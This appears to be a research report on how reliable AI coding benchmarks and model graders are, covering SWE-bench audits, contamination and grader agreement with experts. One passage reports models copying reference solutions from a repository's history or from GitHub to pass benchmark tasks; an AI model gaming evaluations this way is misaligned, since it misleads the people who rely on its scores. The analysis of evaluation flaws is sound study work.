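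The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, but the panel was also worth only about two votes on a task with clearer answers. Models have improved since then, and Kohli didn't test long answers or code, so the exact figures may not carry over. The formula still applies, and anyone with a human-marked sample can measure φ before paying for a larger panel.

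### Blockers multiply mistakes

Suppose a rubric has ten blockers, and the grader marks each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. A faultless answer passes only if all ten marks are correct, which happens with probability

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

The other 40% of faultless answers score zero. If the same ten criteria had equal weights and no blockers, a faultless answer would average 95%.

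| Accuracy on each blocker | 5 blockers | 10 blockers | 20 blockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

*Share of faultless answers that pass*

Blockers are much better at stopping bad answers. An answer that violates one of the ten passes only if the grader misses the violation and marks the other nine correctly, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.03. The rubric as a whole has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.03. If 80% of a model's answers violate no blockers and the rest violate one each, its observed pass rate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 49%.

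Correlated mistakes make extra votes less useful, but they do less damage here. If all the grader's mistakes fell on the same 5% of faultless answers, the other 95% would pass.

If two runs of the grader erred independently, blocking an answer only when the same blocker fails both times would let 98% of faultless answers through. But answers with one violation would pass 10% of the time instead of 3%, and two runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent. Having a person check every failed blocker avoids these false rejections without letting more violations through, but in this example it means checking about half the answers. Raising the grader's accuracy on each blocker to 99% would reduce that to about 27 answers in 100, of which 20 contain a violation.

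## Expert audits of coding benchmarks

Most of the error rates in those calculations were invented. To find out how often real tests give the wrong result, software engineers have reviewed tasks in SWE-bench and its successors, comparing what the tests require with what the model was told to do.

### The first screening

The programmers who wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests were checking one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the maintainers chose while discussing the pull request. The model's input includes neither the discussion nor the wording, so even a sensible fix will almost certainly fail.

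OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and on whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

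A rule this strict also removes many sound tasks. If each of the three developers wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, at least one of them would object to 27% of those tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss to make the remaining tasks fair. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set has more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

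Some faulty tasks passed the screening for SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. At that rate, the 85 tasks would contain about 30 invalid ones, or 6% of the benchmark. If tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved are invalid at the same rate, the estimate rises to 10%.

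### Narrow and wide tests

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a larger audit of SWE-bench Verified, covering the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

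| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one way of writing the solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check features the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| **Total** | **82** | **59.4%** |

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The issue concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In a line such as `a: str = None`, the type hint `str` means that `a` should hold text, and the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who originally fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. A model could produce the right diagram with a differently named helper, or with none, but the test file would then stop with an import error before running any tests.

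The wide tests in OpenAI's other example come from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses the answer 0. This is a real bug, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17. But the pull request that fixed it also fixed two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime. The task description mentions only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

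The figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked tasks that its model had trouble with, and an unfair test is one reason for having trouble. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks and the other 362 tasks are all sound, the rate is

82 / 500 = 16.4%

This is a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Auditing tasks that a model failed also makes it harder to find tests that are too lax, because a model easily passes those.

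OpenAI's minimum is higher than the top of Brand and Denain's range, even though Brand and Denain say they judged strictly to get an upper bound. The gap comes from the share of hard tasks that reviewers rejected, which was 35% for Brand and Denain and 59% for OpenAI. The number of hard tasks was similar, since Brand and Denain's 10% implies about 143 and OpenAI had 138. OpenAI's figure has better support, with six or more reviewers for each task and a second check of their findings. But in 2024 three developers had passed every one of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers rejected, so careful readers can miss such faults or disagree about how serious they are.

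### Passing an unfair test from memory

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But a model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the detail that the task description leaves out.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

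Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model's training data includes the benchmark's tasks or solutions. To look for more evidence of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference solution and could change its approach between turns. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people then reviewed the examples for publication.

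All three models had memorized at least some tasks. A chat version of GPT-5.2 produced the change in the reference solution when given a short piece of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another solution word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI published examples instead of a rate, and the examples show that contamination exists but not how much it raises each model's score.

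Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. Suppose two equally capable models both write a correct fix for all 500 tasks. One has never seen the solutions and fails the 82 tasks with flawed tests. The other has memorized the required names and messages for half of those 82, so it scores 91.8% while the first scores 83.6%.

A model that solves a flawed task may have remembered the answer, but it may also have guessed a natural name or followed a convention in the surrounding code. Near the top of the scale, where most of the remaining tasks are hard or unfair, even a little memorization can decide which model ranks first. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

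### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent these problems when they built SWE-Bench Pro. Besides giving the model the names that the tests use, they had people rewrite the issues and add lists of requirements based partly on the tests. Annotators removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant. The public tasks come from projects with licenses that may discourage AI companies from training on their code. In its questioning, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified.

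OpenAI nevertheless withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter compared each task's instructions and tests with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

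The audit sorted the faults into four categories. "Overly strict tests" is another name for narrow tests, and "underspecified prompts" are descriptions that leave out something the tests check, as in the SymPy task. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, give examples from the same 731 tasks. In one, the instructions require a program to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder's name if it can't read an application's own name. Two systems followed this and reported `Sample.app`. The test expects `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step the instructions don't mention. In another task, the model has to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests cover only what happens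 when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or finds anything passes. In a third task, the instructions specify one type of object as a function's input, but the test supplies another.

OpenAI's two reviews agreed on the category of a fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents.

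### How 80% can pass when 30% are broken

Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 70%. Models must therefore have passed many of the broken tasks, and OpenAI's figures give a minimum for how many:

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
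| All other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a rate of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is low coverage | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks passed despite another main fault, at least | 26 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests are often too easy to pass, which explains some of these passes but can't explain all of them. On at least 26 tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', either the model passed despite a different main fault or the reviewers were wrong to call the task broken.

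Models can guess, remember or sometimes look up a missing requirement. The SWE-Bench Pro containers included each project's full version history, including the reference solution. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, a startup that offers a rival benchmark, reviewed some of the runs and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the solution from this history in more than 12% of them. Copying accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Dan and colleagues report that another frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

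A score of 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low. Strict tests and misleading prompts lower it, while low-coverage tests and copying raise it, and the net effect can differ between models.

### Repairing the tasks

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI (which built SWE-Bench Pro) and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. That doesn't mean two-thirds of the verdicts were wrong. For 223 of the tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary. Tests that demanded something the instructions didn't state were the main problem in 141 tasks, or 19%. Insufficient tests were the main problem in 34, or 4.7%, close to the figure from OpenAI's agents.

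Repairing a task shows what happens when a suspected fault is gone. Dan and colleagues generally left the tests alone and added the missing facts to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to write a program from the new text and pass the hidden tests. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any of the four combinations of model and agent software that the team had tried. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15 of the 18. Newer models or extra hints in the text may explain some of that gain, but missing information is the most likely reason that so many tasks went from unsolved to solved by every frontier system.

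The best system solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Faults in the benchmark accounted for part of the models' apparent room for improvement.

### Datacurve's audit of the same tests

Datacurve introduced its benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026, along with an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives in its summary of the audit. VentureBeat gives more precise figures of 8.5% and 24% and describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, or 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem.

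VentureBeat writes that the tests accepted wrong solutions "8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and that about a third of all the verdicts were wrong. Unless VentureBeat got the one-third figure by mistakenly adding two separate rates, the percentages are almost certainly shares of all reviewed runs, which add up to 32.5%. If they were shares of the wrong solutions and of the correct ones, the overall error rate would be an average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%.

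This makes the tests look worse. Suppose, for illustration, that half the runs passed. Then 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5% of the runs were correct. The tests would have rejected 37% of the correct solutions (24/65.5) and accepted 25% of the wrong ones (8.5/34.5). At these rates, TPR − FPR is only 0.39, so a real 10-point gap between two models would shrink to about 4 points.

Datacurve's random sample avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's selection, but it covers only 30 tasks. All the runs on one task are graded by the same tests, so 900 runs provide much less information than 900 separate tasks would. If every run on a given task got the same kind of verdict, the 95% margin of error around the 24% would be about 15 points.

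The audit also counts every disagreement between the tests and the model judge as a test error, though people didn't make the final judgments and VentureBeat gives no error rate for the judge. On DeepSWE, the same method found 0.3% false acceptances and 1.1% false rejections. The judge is therefore unlikely to have been erratic in general, but it may have been less accurate on SWE-Bench Pro's descriptions, which are about twice as long as DeepSWE's. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to want its rival's tests to look bad, although it published its data and the models' runs.

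Outside checks of DeepSWE support some of Datacurve's claims and qualify others. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call its tests the strongest official ones they examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. This doesn't contradict the 0.3%, which is a share of model-written patches. The tests can pass faulty patches, but they rarely did so in Datacurve's sample.

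In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions against the tests for its task. At first they all failed because Kim's machine lacked a necessary piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, for reasons Kim couldn't determine. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) later fixed problems caused by changes in outside packages and removed some flaky tests.

### False alarms

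Auditors can also be too harsh. A determined reviewer can think of an unusual fix that almost any test would reject. An audit can measure this with a blind control, by mixing in some tasks already known to be sound, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counting how many they reject. Neither OpenAI audit reports doing this. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, every task the engineers saw had already failed the automated filter, and they could read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion.

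Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 tasks that AI agents had flagged as faulty. The engineers rejected the complaint on 45 of them, including 26 where the agents had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured the rate of false alarms directly. They asked two language models whether a task's tests would reject any reasonable correct fix, and flagged the task only if both said yes. In one task they describe, a Django date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the result to be exactly `"0-0-0"`, which does not appear in the issue. A fix that returned the invalid date as entered, as Django already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

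All three developers had approved the sound control tasks in 2024, and at least 90% of the top 30 systems had solved them with varied patches. The two models together flagged 4 of 94 such tasks, and 100 of 112 tasks that earlier audits had found too strict. The choice of auditor mattered a great deal, since one model alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks and the other flagged 4%.

The pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23.4%. The correction for an imperfect grader from the previous section works for an imperfect auditor too:

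(0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043) = 0.225

The estimate of about 22% is consistent with OpenAI's minimum of 16%. It may still be off, because the control tasks were clear cases and the models' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown. The two models flagged 35% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, but this figure can't be corrected for false alarms, because there is no set of sound Pro tasks on which to measure their rate.

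In each of the four false alarms, the models had correctly noticed a detail that the tests required but the description didn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message. Nearly every leading system made the expected choice anyway, so such a test could reject a correct solution but rarely does. Whether it counts as faulty depends on the purpose of the audit. A benchmark's maintainers might want to fix it, but it has little effect on today's scores.

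To check whether the flagged tests had rejected correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the reference solution. After regrading, 61% of the patches passed. Because loosening any test lets more patches through, they also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. Many of these patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. If every regraded patch that passed were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, but the real gain is probably smaller.

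*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required stronger proof in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. An AI auditor could call a task's tests too strict only after writing a different fix and running the tests to show that they rejected it. The audit found such a fix for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and auditors from two model families agreed on 963 of them. Running the code proves that the tests reject the fix, but whether the fix is right still depends on how someone reads the task description.

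In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score helps only if reviewers choose the subset by reading the tasks, because dropping the tasks that models fail would raise scores even if every test were fair.

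## How often model graders agree with human experts

When evaluators use a model grader in place of experts, they usually justify it with an agreement study.

### One criterion at a time

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a benchmark for graders. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one model output with one criterion, and the grader decides whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is a transcript of a coding agent's messages, commands and their results. The transcripts average about 49,400 tokens, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread throughout a transcript. To check that an agent read every file before editing it, for example, a grader has to find every edit.

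A hired team and an in-house group independently marked all the items. The hired team had been the most accurate of several candidates in a trial. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled each disagreement by rechecking the output. The marking took about 500 hours.

The researchers then tested 18 models. The scores below are balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria for each kind of output.

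| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| **Hired team** | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| **In-house group** | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| **Average of both groups** | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, the best model did as well as people. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 came within about a point of the human average, but the two groups of human graders differed widely. It did 3 points better than the in-house group and 5 points worse than the hired team, so skilled human graders still have a clear lead.

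The human scores also have a built-in advantage, because when both human groups gave the same verdict, it became the official answer. If they made the same mistake, both got credit for it, and a model that gave the right verdict was marked wrong.

Accuracy also varied by category. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on criteria about the format of research reports but 86.4 on criteria about their logic. On coding transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on criteria about planning and 72.1 on criteria about tool use. The coding categories are small, however. Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria are unmet, and if these are spread evenly across the categories, about 16 of them concern tool use. One wrong verdict on those 16 would change a model's score for the category by 3 points.

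*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on other kinds of programming work: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). People and three models marked the same 200 criteria. Kappa between the model and human marks was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's grader.

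SWE Atlas gives credit for a task only if the output meets every mandatory criterion, so the grader's mistakes compound across criteria, as they do with blockers. If half the criteria are met, a kappa of 0.88 means that the grader and the human experts agree on 94% of all criteria. If every disagreement were an independent mistake by the grader, a faultless answer with ten mandatory criteria would pass 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). The real figure is probably higher, partly because some disagreements will be human errors. Even so, evaluators who report task scores should measure agreement on whole tasks as well as on single criteria.

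### Half-met criteria and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' mistakes and found two common patterns. In one, the grader accepted partial evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, but none of the required details.

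In other cases, a grader added its own requirement. One answer correctly described GitHub's filters for code that matches public projects, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard, although the criterion didn't require that wording.

A grader can also judge whether the model behaved sensibly instead of whether it met the criterion. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a coding assistant had confidential instructions not to reveal passwords or keys, and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The criterion asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The grader passed the response because it kept the key secret, even though it had cited the rule.

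Strictness depended on the task as well as the model. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, often treating optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted near misses, while Claude was stricter. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a grader will be equally strict on different kinds of output.

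### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the prompt affects a grader's accuracy, running six models on a fifth of the benchmark with two alternative prompts. A strict prompt allowed a pass only if the output met the criterion explicitly and completely, while a flexible one allowed equivalent wording.

On coding transcripts, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on these transcripts. The sample was also small, with about 170 coding criteria, perhaps 30 of them unmet, so a few changed verdicts could move a score by several points. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a prompt that improves one grader can make another worse.

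Grading several criteria in one call reduced performance much more on coding transcripts than on research reports. With two to four criteria per call, scores on reports changed by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On transcripts, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call than with one. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five criteria, and Kimi K2.6 lost 20 with only two. Rao and Callison-Burch had found little difference between single and separate calls, but their texts were much shorter. It is reasonable to grade a whole rubric in one call for an essay, but risky for a long transcript.

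Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same model helped a little, by at most 1.2 points on research reports and 4.5 on coding transcripts. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. But GPT-OSS-120B's score on coding transcripts fell by 3.6 points with nine votes. On about a fifth of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right, so voting removed its occasional correct verdicts.

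Voting helps even less when a grader's verdicts rarely vary between runs. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times, and all five runs agreed on 99.2% of 510 criteria. That grader will therefore repeat nearly all of its mistakes in every run.

A panel of different models might do better. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. If overlap means the share of two models' combined mistakes that both made, independent mistakes on the reports would overlap by only about 4%. The observed 16.1% would then imply an error correlation of roughly 0.2, making the three models worth about two independent votes. That is more independent votes per model than Kohli's nine models gave, but it is an estimate from the overlap, because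 the voting experiment used only repeated runs of one model.

### How ties turn 85% into 0.48

Graders in RuVerBench judge a single output, while Norman and colleagues studied graders that choose the better of two answers. They tested 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

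On MT-Bench, a grader that matched the experts 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two figures to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because there are three possible verdicts (the first answer, the second answer or a tie). But with a chance level of one-third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

Ties are a more likely explanation for most of the gap. The 85% leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, whereas the kappa appears to include them. Suppose experts prefer the first answer in 40 comparisons, prefer the second in 40 and call 20 a tie. A grader always picks a winner, choosing each position half the time, and matches the experts on 85% of the 80 comparisons that have one. That makes 68 matches out of 100. The chance level is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so

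κ = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47

Without ties, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. In this example, chance agreement accounts for 15 points of the drop from 85%, and ties account for the other 23. RewardBench has no ties. A grader that was right 94% of the time there had a kappa of 0.88, which is the value the formula gives for an even split.

The two figures therefore measure different things. The 85% shows how well a grader picks the winner when experts prefer one output. The kappa also penalizes a grader for picking a winner when experts see a tie, which matters if an evaluator wants to know whether two models are equally good.

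### Why the best grader depends on the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but only the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. The paper's abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but the main text gives 15, which matches its published kappas.

One reason is that the MT-Bench results were close together. All 21 kappas fell between 0.376 and 0.511, so models next to each other in the ranking differed by less than 0.01 on average, and small differences could move a model several places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

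The benchmarks also test different skills. MT-Bench tests whether a grader chooses the answer that people prefer, while JudgeBench tests whether it notices that a proof or a program is wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench, between 0.451 and 0.457, but on JudgeBench they scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Someone choosing a grader for mathematics by its MT-Bench score would have missed almost all of that improvement.

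Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first or second on all three benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 never ranked below fourth. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to make the comparison more even, so the rankings might change if the models could reason freely before answering. Peng and colleagues left reasoning on, usually at the highest setting. The possible effect of reasoning settings is another reason to test a grader in the configuration the evaluation will use.

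### A repeatable preference for one position

Norman and colleagues also ran each comparison several times and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader on MT-Bench, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

A grader that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable too, so only swapping the answers can reveal such a preference.

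The study included both orders of each pair and measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, at 0.192, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.125, even though Flash had a test-retest score of 0.988. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was only 0.002, so models from the same family can differ greatly. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on about 2% of pairs, compared with an average of 17.3% for the 17 models tested.

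Answer length seemed to affect the verdict much less than position did. For all 21 models, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011. That is reassuring for this benchmark and prompt, but a correlation can miss a real bias. For instance, if the longer answers were slightly worse, a preference for length could cancel out a preference for quality.

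### Simple prompts and specific criteria

Dev and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, compared five ways of setting up a grader:

- **Single rubric:** the model receives the experts' rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each item on an existing list in a separate call.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits a general rubric into smaller criteria, and software chooses their weights.
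- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that work well on artificial examples.

The tests covered school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers and logs of AI agents ordering DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
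| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The simplest method was the best or close to it on every task. Dev and colleagues suggest that prompt optimization did badly because the artificial examples weren't similar enough to the real answers. In their headline result, a single rubric reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to weaker baseline models, not relative to the other four methods. They tested only older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and no reasoning models, so newer graders may handle the complicated methods better.

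In a small trial, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also graded essays more accurately than three administrative assistants, by 3 percentage points. It was also more accurate on biology answers than three research assistants without advanced training in the subject, but that difference was not statistically significant after accounting for variation between individual graders. Dev and colleagues estimate that the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. The results support replacing non-experts on such tasks, but they are preliminary because each group had only three people.

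A simple prompt can still contain very specific criteria. In RAND's test, specialists had written a separate list of points for each biology question. In *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, a review of research on grading legal work, Nagl (2026) concludes that a rubric written for the task increases agreement between model and human graders more than anything else does.

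Some of the best evidence that grading guidance improves agreement comes from tests that gave the same model different instructions. When GPT-5 received the grading scheme and a sample solution, its agreement with the instructor, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 on German public-law exams and from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law exams. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On four US law exams, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and the professor's was 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Asking for a separate score on each part of the rubric brought no further gain, which fits RAND's finding.

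The same German materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, however, and the public-law sample had only 16 scripts. In another study that Nagl covers, lawyers judged answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their choices between pairs correlated with the intended order at 0.91, but their rubric scores correlated with it at only 0.15. Nagl points out that nobody had checked those rubrics against graded answers, and that the answers differed in every respect at once, which made them easy to compare as a whole. A rubric has the advantage of showing what an answer got wrong, but it can be expected to rank answers correctly only if it has been well tested.

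### When the experts disagree

An agreement study treats human verdicts as the truth, even when people disagree about them. Nagl describes a German practice exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts. The graders had a model solution but no points scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 US study, 17 professors graded the same essays. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17.

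A model grader can look better than the experts when it is compared with their majority verdict and they are compared with one another. In a benchmark of legal research, the models' kappa with the majority verdict of three lawyers was 0.71 to 0.73, while the lawyers' kappa with one another was 0.64. Nagl warns that these figures aren't directly comparable. Suppose three lawyers and a model are each right on 90% of yes-or-no criteria, and their mistakes are independent. Two lawyers agree with each other 82% of the time. Their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time, so the model agrees with it 87.8% of the time. The model's agreement rate is almost 6 points higher than the lawyers', although all four are equally accurate. A fairer test would compare each lawyer with the majority of the others, and the model with the same majorities.

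Majority verdicts can also hide legitimate disagreement. In a study of Thai bar exams, the rules didn't settle how to grade certain answers, and examiners interpreted the rules differently. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading.

Some benchmarks report only how well model graders agree with each other, not how well they agree with people. According to Nagl, one benchmark based on Brazilian exams for judges reports an agreement of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that make the same mistakes would agree just as well. Raghavendra and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they also compare their model graders with human ones. The model graders had kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 with each other, and the comparison with human marks shows that they weren't merely repeating one another's mistakes.

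### What happens to unclear criteria

Both RuVerBench and SWE Atlas leave out many of the criteria that are hardest to grade. For RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" without a date or source to check against. They also dropped criteria that depended on personal preference or combined several independent conditions. For SWE Atlas, three experts reviewed every task, and a criterion was removed if at least two found it invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous.

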